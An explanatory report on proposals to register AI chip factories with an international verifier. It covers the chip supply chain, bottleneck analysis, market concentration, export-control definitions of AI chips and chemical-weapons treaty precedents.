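# Registering AI chip production facilities with a central verifier

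## What would be registered, and how an AI chip is made

An AI chip is a processor built for training or running large AI models in data centres. Nvidia's data-centre GPUs and Google's TPUs are the best-known kinds. Few firms can design such chips and fewer can manufacture them, so AI governance researchers think governments could use the factories to track how much computing power the world is adding. One proposal is a production registry, a list of the plants that make AI chips, with their declared capacity and output. A central body, the verifier, would keep the list and check whether the declarations are true and complete. No such registry exists today.

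*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) states the idea most plainly. The paper surveys ways countries could check one another's compliance with an agreement on AI. Scher and Thiergart wrote it for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that regards advanced AI as a threat to human survival. The proposal is a two-sentence row in a long table of measures for locating AI chips. Firms at the most important points of the supply chain would have to "register their production facilities with a central verifier", and the choice of firms should probably be based on a careful study of current bottlenecks and crucial actors. The row does not specify which plants would register, what they would declare or who the verifier would be.

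*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives the registry a feasibility rating of "High" and a lead time of under a year. "High" means that Scher and Thiergart know of no major technological hurdle, and the lead time covers both designing the measure and putting it in place. For both estimates, they assume political will on the scale of the American response to the attacks of 11 September 2001. They call their assumptions very optimistic and have low confidence in most of the ratings. The estimates therefore show only whether governments that badly wanted a registry could set one up quickly, but they are still useful for comparing measures. A chain of custody, in which firms document every transfer and storage of components, is rated only "Medium" and would take one to three years, presumably because every firm that handles a part would need new record-keeping,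 whereas a registry needs a list of plants and a form to fill in.

### Earlier and later versions

The idea developed over about two years, and what would be reported changed during that time. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) sets out a system for checking compliance with rules on training large models. The system's third part is monitoring the chip supply chain, so that nobody could avoid discovery by amassing untracked chips. According to Curtis and Wyckoff's post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the scheme would require the few suppliers of advanced chips to record their sales and report the buyers to the verifier.

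*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) extends registration to chip manufacture. An appendix works through a hypothetical treaty under which states notify an international organisation of their cutting-edge AI chips and the machines that make them. Baker wanted to show that methods with a track record in nuclear arms control could handle most of the verification, and says that the scheme is not a policy suggestion.

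Scher and Thiergart made plants the thing to be registered and worded the duty as falling on the supply chain itself, whereas Baker had placed it on states. They credit Shavit and Baker for their entry on a registry of chip owners, but no one for the entry on production.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) contains the most detailed version of the proposal so far. It calls for a "Compute Pause Button", a set of controls that governments could use to halt AI training above a chosen scale. The paper takes most of its mechanisms from Scher and Thiergart, but adds that manufacturers would report production volumes, technical specifications and sales records to the registry. The section heading refers to all chip production facilities, but the text applies the requirement only to makers of chips above a performance threshold, which a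 group of governments would first have to define. MIRI researchers have also drafted a full treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*.

### From design to server

What a registry could record depends on how the chip is made, and at most stages of manufacture there is no chip to count. An Nvidia data-centre GPU is a good example because other AI chips are made in much the same way.

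**Design.** Nvidia's engineers lay out the circuits with electronic design automation software and send the finished layout to a foundry, a firm that makes chips to other firms' designs. At this stage Nvidia has only design files. It owns no plant that processes wafers, so a registration duty that applied only to factory owners would miss the firm that orders the chips and knows best how many it has ordered.

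**Wafer processing.** The foundry (for Nvidia, mainly TSMC of Taiwan) starts with a blank silicon wafer, a disc 300 millimetres across. Inside a plant called a fab, machines deposit thin films on the wafer, print patterns on them with light and etch away the unwanted material, repeating these steps layer by layer for about three months. The finest layers need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which the Dutch company ASML makes. The finished wafer carries many copies of the logic die, the piece of silicon that does the computing. Based on their dimensions, about sixty dies of the largest size fit on one wafer. Some will be defective, and foundries keep the defect rate a commercial secret.

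The foundry holds the wafers throughout this step. The same production line can also make processors for phones or ordinary servers, so a fab's capacity sets only an upper limit on its output of AI chips. To estimate the output more closely, a verifier would have to know which designs went onto which wafers.

SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in plants separate from those that make the logic dies. HBM consists of thin memory dies stacked and wired together vertically. Most AI chips need several stacks beside the logic die, which would otherwise spend much of its time waiting for data. The memory maker holds the stacks until it ships them to the packaging plant.

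**Advanced packaging** joins the logic dies and memory stacks. TSMC's process, called CoWoS, places them on a thin layer with very fine wiring, then mounts the assembly on a base that connects it to a circuit board. TSMC does much of this work itself and passes some to outsourced assembly and test companies (OSATs) such as ASE and Amkor. At this stage, the packaging firm has custody of parts from several suppliers, which the designer may already have paid for.

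A working AI chip exists as a single object only after packaging. The number of parts per chip varies by product. Nvidia's B200 joins two logic dies and eight memory stacks in one package, while its earlier H100 has one logic die. The number of dies leaving the fab will therefore not equal the number of finished chips, even if everyone in the supply chain is honest.

The foundry or a test company tests the dies while they are still on the wafer, and a test company tests the chips again after packaging. Some chips fail completely. Others work with part of the circuit switched off, and the designer can sell them as a lower-grade product. Rejects matter to a verifier because someone could easily divert a chip and record it as scrapped.

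**Server assembly.** Contract manufacturers such as Foxconn, Quanta and Wistron mount the chips on boards and build the boards into servers or whole racks. The servers then go to a server brand, a cloud company or another buyer, and from there to a data centre.

At almost every one of these handovers, the firm holding the chips may not be the firm that owns them. A test company, for example, may hold thousands of chips that belong to Nvidia but that Nvidia's staff have never handled. This has some use for a registry, because the designer's orders and the packager's shipping records are separately kept records of the same goods.

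### Three different registers

Proposals for AI governance include several registries with similar names. The production registry covers a chip until it leaves the factory. An ownership registry tracks who owns it after that, and a data-centre registry describes the buildings where chips might be housed.

| Register | Who reports | What an entry holds | When it changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production registry | Firms in the chip supply chain | A plant, its capacity and its output | A plant opens, expands or reports new output |
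| Ownership registry | Chip owners and data-centre operators | A chip, its owner and its location | A chip is sold or moved |
| Data-centre registry | Data-centre operators | A site that holds AI chips or could hold them later | A site opens or is converted |

Scher and Thiergart propose all three. Their data-centre registry would include sites that have no AI chips yet. Their example threshold is a power draw above one megawatt, roughly what 1,000 Nvidia H100 chips use, and they estimate that thousands to tens of thousands of sites exceed it. A registry this broad would include many buildings that have nothing to do with AI.

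The categories in the table overlap in practice. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose that manufacturers report where their chips go as well as how many they make, which would supply the first entry in an ownership record. They add a separate chain-of-custody system that gives every chip an identifier at manufacture and tracks it through later transfers. They also list equipment and materials that a regulator should track separately, including EUV machines, design software, and the equipment for making HBM and for packaging. A production registry could supply data to all of these systems, but on its own it would not show a verifier who is using a chip two years after it left the factory.

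### Why begin at the factory

The main purpose of a production registry is to supply a total against which other records can be compared. An ownership registry on its own holds the chips that owners chose to report. If it lists 4.9 million chips, nobody can tell from the list whether another 50,000 are sitting in an unreported building. With a production figure, the comparison is a subtraction:

*missing chips = chips made − chips registered to owners − chips known to be in storage, in transit or destroyed*

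In a hypothetical example, registered plants finish 5 million chips, owners register 4.9 million of them, and documents show that another 50,000 are in warehouses or were scrapped. The remaining 50,000 are missing, which gives the verifier a reason to question particular firms about particular shipments.

The example also shows how exact the figures would have to be. A gap of 50,000 chips is one per cent of that output, which many businesses would put down to sloppy records. Yet Scher and Thiergart worry about sites with as few as 5,000 chips, a tenth of one per cent of the output, because advances in distributed training may let several such sites carry out one large training run together. A registry with less exact accounts than that could still expose a large diversion, but a patient smuggler could take chips in numbers too small for it to detect.

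A false production figure is worse than an imprecise one because it can hide missing chips completely. If a plant makes 110 chips but declares 100, and the other ten never enter any register, subtracting registered chips from declared production gives zero. Baker separates three ways this could happen: a declared machine produces more than its owner reports, a declared fab contains an undeclared machine, or a whole fab stays secret. In the first two cases, registration gives inspectors an address and a claim to test. A secret fab isn't on the register, so inspectors have to start their search from other evidence, such as sales of chip-making equipment.

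Scher and Thiergart expect less from searching for data centres directly than from monitoring the factories. They cite an estimate of tens of thousands of data centres worldwide, of which only a small fraction probably house AI chips, and these are hard to tell from the rest at a distance. They think a state may be able to generate substantial power covertly, so even a site with 100,000 H100 chips, which draw about 130 megawatts, might escape notice. They allow that a search might work if only sites with more than 50,000 chips mattered. MIRI's *Summary* (2026), an informal digest of the report, also favours tracking chips, because many data centres do not train AI and the supply chain is easier to secure.

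A second purpose of registration is to help enforce rules on chip design. Some proposals would require chips to confirm their own location or to stop working without a licence from a regulator. Such a rule works only if every new chip has the required feature, and a verifier cannot check this without knowing where chips are made. Scher and Thiergart therefore write that securing the supply chain would likely involve registration of key production facilities, inspections of fabs, and shared export controls on chip-making equipment.

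A registry of new production would not cover chips that already exist. According to the 2024 report, there were millions of them and no known central effort to track them. The registry's coverage would improve as newer and faster chips made up more of the world's computing power, which Scher and Thiergart expect to take more than a year. Until then, governments would have to find the older chips by asking owners to declare them, or through intelligence work and whistleblowers.

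Starting with production is attractive in practice because few facilities are involved. Scher and Thiergart write that fewer than 20 facilities fabricate cutting-edge AI chips, citing a 2024 paper by Sastry and colleagues, *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, and TSMC's own list of its fabs, which they consulted in October 2024. That number is now two years old, and TSMC has since begun volume production in Arizona, so a verifier would need a fresh count before writing rules based on it. The count also covers only wafer processing, not HBM plants, packaging lines or test houses. Whether all of these belong in the registry depends on which steps a cheater could skip or do elsewhere.

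## How bottlenecks and crucial firms are identified

Scher and Thiergart left the choice of firms to a future study of the supply chain, and nobody has yet published a method for that study. The procedure below is therefore an illustration, though it relies on data that supply-chain researchers already collect. The verifier first maps every step in making an AI chip and the firms that perform it. It then asks five questions about each step:

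1. Can a chip maker do without the step?
2. How few firms perform it?
3. How long would a newcomer take to match them?
4. How much of the output goes into AI chips?
5. Can an inspector count the output?

The first three questions determine whether a step is a bottleneck. The last two determine whether it is worth registering, because a verifier would learn little about AI chips from some irreplaceable steps.

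### Mapping the supply chain

Researchers have already done much of the mapping. The Emerging Technology Observatory, a project of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), publishes the *Advanced Semiconductor Supply Chain Dataset* (2022). Its five tables cover the stages of production, the inputs, the providers, who provides which input, and the order of the steps. A verifier could copy this layout, taking candidates for registration from the table of who provides what and using the sequence table to help work out which steps a chip maker cannot avoid.

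A companion website, the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Supply Chain Explorer*, highlights inputs that come from few countries. An input gets the darkest shade if suppliers from one country hold more than 75 per cent of the market, and a medium shade if suppliers from two or three countries do. The Explorer assigns each supplier to the country where its ultimate parent company has its headquarters. That works for studying trade policy but is a poor guide for inspectors. Micron, for example, counts as American, but *삼성 이어 마이크론도 “HBM4 매출 10억달러 돌파…생산 극대화 집중”* (Kim, 2026) reports that it is building a new plant in Taiwan and an advanced packaging site in Singapore that will add to its HBM capacity. The Observatory's data do not include the locations or capacities of plants.

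The OECD has built a Semiconductor Production Database from commercial records of fabs. Five economies (China, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the United States) hold nearly 90 per cent of the world's wafer-processing capacity, and the ten largest manufacturers hold about half. These figures cover all types of chips. A small number of highly specialised fabs dominate the production of advanced logic chips. The database does not yet cover packaging plants or equipment makers, although the OECD may add them later. The lack of packaging data is a serious gap, because a verifier would have to compile its own list of those plants.

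### Applying the five questions

Every AI chip has a logic die, so every chip maker needs a fab. EUV machines are harder to classify. Only ASML makes them, and chip makers need them to mass-produce the most advanced chips, but older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines can print chips nearly as advanced. Lin, in *Beyond TSMC and EUV*, a guest post for the Observatory, cites wide reporting that China's SMIC used DUV equipment to make seven-nanometre chips for Huawei's phones. (The figure is a label for a manufacturing generation, and smaller numbers mean newer ones.) A registry that tracked only EUV machines would miss fabs like SMIC's. HBM is not quite indispensable either, because a designer could use another kind of memory and accept a slower chip.

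A high market share does not prove that a supplier is hard to replace. According to Lin, whose figures date from around 2021, production of the furnaces that grow silicon crystals is highly concentrated, but the Observatory rates this equipment as relatively low in value and complexity. Japan has 88 per cent of the market for wafer handlers, but five other economies, including China, also make them. By contrast, a new fab for the most advanced chips can cost more than $30 billion, according to Yole Group's *The global race for semiconductor manufacturing dominance*.

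Building a plant also takes a long time, even for experienced firms. Micron already makes HBM, but its Taiwanese plant will not ship products until mid-2027, even after the company moved the date up from the end of that year. New memory must then pass the customer's tests. SK Hynix was ready to mass-produce HBM4, the newest generation, in September 2025 and had reached the last stage of Nvidia's tests by late January 2026, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *SK hynix has won two-thirds of Nvidia's next-gen high-bandwidth memory orders* (2026). However, a government making chips for its own use could skip Nvidia's approval and might tolerate a defect rate that would ruin a commercial supplier. The verifier should therefore estimate how soon a newcomer could make usable memory, which may be years before it could compete on price.

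The less specific a production step is to AI, the more unrelated business the registry would cover. TSMC's advanced lines, for example, also make phone processors. MIRI argues, in notes to its draft treaty on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that finished AI chips are easy to tell apart from other chips because current ones have a large HBM capacity and specialised circuits for multiplying matrices, though it concedes that designs will change. The OECD found that a fab set up for analogue or power chips cannot make advanced logic or memory. The verifier could therefore leave a large share of the world's fabs off the list.

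MIRI estimates that only two or three plants can run the five-nanometre TSMC process used to make most AI chips. This list is much shorter than Scher and Thiergart's, which has fewer than 20 facilities, but it would go out of date sooner.

EUV machines are easy to count. Each is about the size of a bus and costs around $150 million, so ASML knows exactly how many it has sold. It is much harder to work out how many AI chips a fab can make. The OECD measures a fab's capacity in wafer starts per month, converted to the equivalent number of 8-inch wafers, regardless of chip type, die size or the share of dies that work. Modern logic fabs use 12-inch wafers, which have 2.25 times the area, so a fab with a capacity of 10,000 8-inch equivalents a month can process about 4,400 wafers. At sixty large dies per wafer, that makes roughly 267,000 dies, enough for 133,000 chips with two dies each. This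 is an upper limit because it assumes that every die works and that the fab makes nothing else.

### Measuring concentration

Economists usually measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squared market shares:

*HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²*

Each *s* is one firm's share in per cent. A monopoly scores 100², or 10,000, while ten firms of equal size score 1,000. The 2023 US merger guidelines classify a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

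ASML makes all EUV machines, so its 100 per cent is the only term in the sum of squared market shares. For the advanced logic used in AI chips, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* gives TSMC about 90 per cent and no figures for its rivals. TSMC's share contributes about 8,100 to the sum, and the rest of the market can add at most about 100, if one firm holds the remaining 10 per cent. The memory shares come from Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026). The memory dies in HBM are a form of DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers.

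| Market | Shares in per cent | HHI |
|---|---|---|
| EUV machines | ASML 100 | 10,000 |
| Advanced logic for AI chips | TSMC about 90, others unknown | 8,100 to 8,200 |
| HBM, second quarter of 2025 | SK Hynix 64, Micron 21, Samsung 15 | 4,762 |
| HBM, second quarter of 2026 | SK Hynix 50, Samsung 33, Micron 18 | 3,913 |
| All DRAM, second quarter of 2026 | Samsung 38, SK Hynix 25, Micron 24, CXMT 10, Nanya 2, others 1 | 2,750 |

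The HBM shares for 2026 add up to 101 because of rounding, which slightly raises the index.

All of these markets are highly concentrated by the American standard, but the index depends on how the analyst defines the market. Yole Group puts TSMC at 68 per cent of the open foundry market in 2025, and on that definition the index falls to between 4,624 and 5,648. In semiconductor manufacturing as a whole, TSMC has about 32 per cent and contributes only 1,024 to the index. A verifier concerned with AI chips should use the narrowest market that includes every plausible maker of them.

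The index can also change when the verifier's workload does not. Between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, it fell by 849 points for HBM, mainly because Samsung took sales from SK Hynix. A competition authority would welcome this, but a verifier would still have the same three firms to register and the same plants to inspect. The number of firms, and of plants, that make 99 per cent of the output would be a better guide to its workload.

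Market shares also measure revenue, which can change without any change in production. Herald Business' *Micron closes in on SK hynix in DRAM market share* (2026) quotes a Counterpoint director who attributes SK Hynix's loss of DRAM market share partly to prices. Ordinary memory became much more expensive while HBM became cheaper, and HBM makes up a larger part of SK Hynix's sales than of its rivals'. A registry should count memory stacks, or their capacity in bits, instead of dollars.

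The figures for newcomers are also the least stable. In August 2026 Herald Business reported, from Counterpoint's data, that the Chinese memory maker CXMT had 7 per cent of the DRAM market in the second quarter. Counterpoint Research later published a table that put CXMT's share for the same quarter at 10 per cent. The figures for Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron each changed by one percentage point. CXMT is important to a verifier despite its small market share, because it could become the first large supplier of HBM outside those three firms.

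### A test of coverage

There may be a way around even a very concentrated step, so the verifier needs to test the whole set of registered plants as well as each step. No published proposal contains such a test, and the one described here is an illustration. Its basic condition is that every route to a finished AI chip, meaning a complete set of plants that can together make one, must include at least one registered plant.

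Suppose that the registry covers TSMC's fabs and the HBM plants of SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. Registered steps are in bold in these four hypothetical routes:

- Route A: **TSMC die** + **SK Hynix memory** → Amkor packaging → finished chip
- Route B: **TSMC die** + ordinary memory → Amkor packaging → finished chip
- Route C: SMIC die + **Samsung memory** → Chinese packaging → finished chip
- Route D: SMIC die + CXMT memory → Chinese packaging → finished chip

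The registry works for the first three routes but fails for Route D. To fix this, it would have to include SMIC, CXMT or the packaging plant. Adding another supplier of TSMC or Nvidia would not help, however important that supplier is to the market. The law should therefore define the duty to register by production step, so that it applies to any plant making logic dies for AI chips. A fixed list of today's largest firms would fail as soon as a new firm could do the same work.

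If only one plant on each production route is registered, the verifier has a declaration but nothing to compare it with. Registering a second step, performed by an independent firm, allows a cross-check. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, concludes that every verification tool is imperfect and that tools often have to be combined to make up for one another's weaknesses. Nvidia's B200, for example, has eight memory stacks. If a foundry declares enough dies for a million B200s, the memory makers should have delivered about eight million stacks for them, plus some allowance for waste. If they delivered 8.4 million, the verifier would want to know what happened to the memory for another 50,000 chips.

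Comparing two firms' records is a reliable check only if the firms are independent. A TSMC fab and a TSMC packaging plant are separate production steps, but dishonest managers could alter the records of both. SK Hynix's records of memory sales provide a stronger check because TSMC does not control them. Firms could still collude, particularly if one government can give orders to all the firms on a production route.

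The test depends on how completely the verifier has mapped the production routes. The map would miss a secret plant or memory chips stockpiled before the registry began.

### Two published lists

Two proposals specify what to monitor. In its notes for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, MIRI suggests a short list based on existing bottlenecks as "a good start". Al Ramiah and colleagues propose a much longer, three-tier list, but it is for tracking components, not for their registry of chip factories, so the two lists are not direct alternatives.

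| Area | MIRI's short list | Al Ramiah and colleagues' longer list |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Nothing | Design software and reusable circuit designs |
| Lithography | EUV machines | EUV machines and their successors, lenses, lasers, photomasks and their parts |
| Other fab equipment | Nothing | Ion implanters, annealing equipment, measuring and inspection tools |
| Materials | Nothing | Pure gases, photoresists, quartz and silicon carbide parts |
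| Logic dies | Fabrication | Only the equipment and materials above |
| Memory and packaging | HBM production, packaging and testing | Machines for making HBM, bonding wafers and dies, and advanced packaging |
| Servers | Assembly | Nothing |

Most items on the short list are manufacturing steps. AI chip production requires making the die and the memory, joining them and testing the result, so the list would pass the coverage test if the duty applied to every plant in the world that performs these steps. It would also involve several firms that keep separate records. EUV machines are the exception, since they are installed in a fab before it produces any chips. MIRI has a good reason for including them, because AI chips are typically useful for only a few years, whereas a fab can keep producing them for many. MIRI is especially worried that a country might join a treaty, build up a chip industry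 and then withdraw.

The longer list would give earlier warning, because a new fab has to buy implanters and measuring tools before it can make anything. The suppliers' records might therefore reveal a plant still under construction. Photomasks are perhaps the most useful addition. They carry the circuit pattern that a lithography machine prints onto the wafer, and each set is made for a particular chip design, so an unexplained order could point to an undeclared AI chip. According to Lin's figures, Japan supplies 53 per cent of advanced photomasks, the United States 40 per cent and Taiwan 7 per cent.

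Many of the other items do badly on the five questions. American firms have 96 per cent of the market for chip design software, but software is easy to copy and move, and Lin points out that American dominance has not kept China and others from designing logic chips. Fabs of many kinds buy pure gases and photoresists, so registering the suppliers would produce a mass of records about chips for cars, phones and washing machines. Fabs use these materials up, so an inspector could not count them later. Every extra item would also need a definition, a threshold and somebody to keep both up to date.

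Neither the short list nor the longer one mentions DUV machines, although both are open-ended and could include them. Adding the most advanced type, ArF immersion scanners, would take little effort because only two firms make them. Lin puts Nikon's market share at 9 per cent and ASML's at 91 per cent, which gives an HHI of 8,362. These machines also make many ordinary chips, so most of the entries would be unrelated to AI chips, but the DUV route seems too important to ignore given SMIC's seven-nanometre chips. The short list with these scanners and photomasks added would probably be a better starting point than either published list.

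### China's separate supply chain

A list of dominant firms is not enough, mainly because China has, or is trying to build, its own version of almost every step. MacroPolo's undated *AI Chips Supply Chain Map* names Huawei's HiSilicon, Cambricon and Biren as emerging designers. SMIC can make seven-nanometre logic. Yole Group expects mainland China to have as much as 30 per cent of the world's foundry capacity by 2031, but much of that will be for older kinds of chips, so the figure is a poor measure of how many AI chips China could make.

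Memory has changed fastest. CXMT's share of the DRAM market rose from 4 per cent in the second quarter of 2025 to 10 per cent a year later. It was 9 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, according to The Korea Times' *Samsung retains top spots in global DRAM market in Q3* (2026). Herald Business reports that a second plant in Beijing could bring CXMT's capacity to about 600,000 wafers a month, close to the 650,000 to 700,000 that Samsung now processes.

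Most of CXMT's output is ordinary memory, and Counterpoint Research does not list the company among HBM suppliers. Making HBM also requires stacking memory dies and getting them to work reliably at high speed, which is a separate skill. Still, a Counterpoint vice-president told Herald Business that the important question for late 2026 was how aggressively CXMT would use the money from its planned share listing to expand capacity for HBM and another advanced type of memory. CXMT makes so many wafers that it could supply a domestic AI chip industry by converting a small part of its production. However, The Korea Times reports that Counterpoint expects CXMT's share of the DRAM market could fall as Korean firms begin supplying HBM4. Route D in the coverage test is plausible in the future, but it is not yet an established source of chips in large numbers.

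Packaging is less of an obstacle for China. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Five quick takeaways on the chip supply chain* lists assembly and packaging among China's strengths, though it adds that China still lacks cutting-edge capabilities in most areas. Chinese equipment makers gained market share in etching, deposition and polishing tools between 2019 and 2024, according to the Observatory's *Updated Supply Chain Explorer for Advanced Semiconductors*. One of them, AMEC, makes etching tools that TSMC has used for its seven- and five-nanometre processes, though not for the finest features.

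Lithography remains China's most serious constraint. The Observatory calls it the most complex category of tool, and China still depends on foreign machines for advanced work. It has DUV scanners that ASML and Nikon sold before export controls tightened, and Chinese engineers are trying to develop EUV machines. If they succeed, ASML will lose its monopoly on EUV machines, and a foreign verifier might never see the new manufacturer's sales records.

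How much this matters depends on whether China joins. Scher and colleagues propose a treaty led jointly by the United States and China, under which SMIC, CXMT and the Chinese packaging firms would register like every other firm. Without China, a registry could still count most of the world's AI chips today, but the chips it missed would be in the country that most worried the other members. Scher and colleagues also warn that supply-chain bottlenecks become more likely to loosen the longer governments wait for an agreement.

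### Keeping the assessment current

Al Ramiah and colleagues call for regular updates to their list of components but do not say how often. Existing maps have not been kept current. The Emerging Technology Observatory released its Explorer in October 2022 and did not publish a major data update until July 2025, when some of the market shares still dated from 2019. The OECD analysis relies on a September 2024 edition of one of its main commercial datasets. Maps of that age are good enough for explaining the industry to policymakers, but a verifier using them in late 2026 would miss most of CXMT's recent growth.

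A full review at least once a year seems reasonable. Using quarterly market shares to trigger reviews would cause too many false alarms, since Samsung more than doubled its share of HBM in a year while the list of suppliers stayed the same. New plants usually take longer than a year to build, so an annual review should catch most of them before they reach full production.

Some events should prompt an immediate review, including the first large shipments of HBM from a fourth company, a working EUV machine from anyone other than ASML, and a successful AI chip that does not need HBM. A new generation of chips can also move production to other plants. Nvidia's Rubin chips use a three-nanometre process, so a verifier that had registered only the two or three five-nanometre plants that MIRI mentions would already need to extend its list.

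## Who must register and what they must declare

Before a government can order firms to register their AI chip plants, it has to define an AI chip. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* notes that American export controls already use technical specifications to distinguish AI chips from other chips. Al Ramiah and colleagues would start from benchmark scores instead.

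### Which chips count

The American definition appears in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). The bureau is the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls. It uses two measures, the first of which is total processing performance (TPP):

*TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length*

MacTOPS is how many trillion times per second the chip can, at its peak, multiply two numbers and add a third. This is most of what an AI chip does. Manufacturers count it as two operations, so the speed on the datasheet is normally 2 × MacTOPS. Bit length is the size of the numbers multiplied. Many chips handle 8-bit numbers twice as fast as 16-bit ones, and multiplying by bit length cancels the difference. If a chip has several processing units, its score is the sum of theirs.

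The second measure divides TPP by the area of the logic dies:

*performance density = TPP ÷ die area in square millimetres*

Nvidia's H200 runs at 989.5 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, according to Introl's *BIS Reverses Course*. Its TPP is therefore 989.5 × 16, or 15,832. The die measures 814 square millimetres, which gives a density of about 19.4. The American rule covers a data-centre chip that fits any row of this table:

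| TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | Any |
| 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 2,400 to under 4,800 | 1.6 to under 5.92 |
| 1,600 or more | 3.2 to under 5.92 |

The bureau added density in 2023 to stop buyers from avoiding the TPP limit by using more, smaller chips, as Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023) explains. If a designer cut the H200 into eight equal chips, each would have a TPP of 1,979 and the same density as the H200, so the rule would still cover them. It would not cover ten equal chips, because each would have a TPP of only 1,583.

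Nvidia found another gap with the H20, which it designed for Chinese customers. The H20 has a die as large as the H200's but is much slower. Its TPP of 2,368 and density of 2.9 put it just outside every row. But its memory is faster than the H100's, which makes it good at running large models. In April 2025, the US government told Nvidia directly that it needed a licence to export the H20 to China.

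TPP does not account for memory. The H100 and H200 have the same TPP, although the H200's memory is about 40 per cent faster. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which relaxed the rules on sales to China, added a limit on total memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can move data to and from its memory. This was at least the second change of measure in a little over two years, since density had earlier replaced a limit on the speed of connections between chips.

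A definition based on particular products would go out of date even faster. JD Supra's *A Mixed Bag of Chips* describes an American import tariff designed to cover chips such as the H200. One of the tariff's two performance ranges covers chips with a TPP between 14,000 and 17,500 and memory bandwidth between 4,500 and 5,000 gigabytes per second. The next model could easily fall outside that range.

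Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest using MLPerf, a set of tests run by the industry body MLCommons that measures how quickly computers train AI models or use them to answer queries. Their proposed working group would set the threshold and include American and EU agencies and the main chip-producing countries of the "Chip 4" alliance (the United States, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan). The group would also need to include China if Chinese plants were to register.

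MLPerf scores reflect memory and software as well as arithmetic, so the H20's fast memory would raise its score. But each score measures a whole system, which may contain one chip or thousands, and manufacturers decide what to submit. MLCommons also replaces its tests as AI models change, which makes scores from different years hard to compare, and better software can push a chip over the threshold months after it left the factory. The most serious problem for a production registry is that a foundry needs to know whether to report a wafer when it starts work on it, but nobody can run the test until the chip exists. Benchmarks would be more useful for reviewing the definition each year than for deciding which wafers to declare.

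A registry might cover any chip with a TPP of at least 4,800, and any chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 and HBM in the package. These conditions are illustrative, but they would cover the H20. The American rule exempts chips with a TPP below 4,800 if their maker neither designs nor markets them for data centres. A registry should omit that exemption, because a government making chips for itself has no need to market them. Omitting it would add entries for chips that have little to do with AI.

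The ten small chips cut from an H200 would still escape declaration. Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023) describes a possible remedy in the American rules, a "gray zone" of chips below the density limit. Sellers of these chips may have to notify the government before selling them. A registry could ask designers to notify it of chips somewhat below the threshold, without requiring a full declaration from the plant.

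The definition should apply to the finished package and then to every die intended for it. Eight dies with a TPP of 1,000 each would look harmless in the fab, but a packaging firm could join them into a chip with a TPP of 8,000. HBM needs its own definition because memory does no processing. The Bureau of Industry and Security covers memory that delivers more than 2 gigabytes per second for each square millimetre of its package or stack, even if the memory does not meet the industry's HBM standards. For a stack of 110 square millimetres, the limit would be 220 gigabytes per second, and each of the H200's six stacks delivers about 800.

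### Firm, plant or state

Al Ramiah and colleagues would require chip manufacturers to register, while Baker would have states make the declarations. TSMC has fabs in several countries, so inspectors could not tell from a company-wide production figure where the dies were made. Each plant should therefore have its own entry, completed by the firm that operates it. Designers such as Nvidia have no fabs, so they would file separately.

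For an international registry, the legal duty would have to fall on states as well. A treaty binds the governments that join it, and a government can inspect or fine a firm on its territory much more easily than an international body can. But a government planning to cheat could alter its firms' declarations before passing them to the verifier. Having each plant send its declaration to the government and the verifier at the same time would make this harder, although the government could still pressure the firm.

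Taiwan is an awkward case because it is not a member of the United Nations and cannot join the Chemical Weapons Convention. But it accepts inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency under an agreement that includes the United States. A chip treaty would need a similar arrangement, or it would leave out the most important fabs in the world.

### Chemical plants and their tonnage thresholds

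The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, requires governments to declare civilian factories that handle certain chemicals. They send the declarations to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons and must pass national laws so that firms supply the information. The convention sorts chemicals into three schedules according to the danger they pose and how much industry uses them. Schedule 1 contains nerve agents such as sarin, which a state may hold only in small amounts for purposes such as research. The thresholds for ordinary industry are higher:

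| Chemicals | Amount in a year above which a site must be declared |
|---|---|
| Schedule 2: BZ, an incapacitating agent | 1 kilogram |
| Schedule 2: other toxic chemicals, such as amiton | 100 kilograms |
| Schedule 2: ingredients for weapons, such as thiodiglycol | 1 tonne |
| Schedule 3: chemicals made in bulk, such as phosgene | 30 tonnes |
| Unlisted organic chemicals containing phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine | 30 tonnes in one plant |
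| Other unlisted organic chemicals | 200 tonnes |

For Schedule 2, the amount counted toward the threshold includes what a plant processes or consumes as well as what it produces. A site must be declared if it exceeded the threshold in any of the past three years or is expected to exceed it next year. The declaration gives the owner, the operator, the exact location, the capacity of each plant and the amounts of each chemical. It also states whether the plant makes only that chemical or several products. Capacity means the output the plant achieved in a test run under the best conditions or, if there is no such figure, the output its designers calculated.

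The last two rows are useful precedents for chips. They cover plants that make nothing on the schedules but might be able to switch, and these plants declare much less detail. A fab that makes phone processors on an advanced process might also be able to switch to AI chips. It could register its address, process and capacity without reporting every product.

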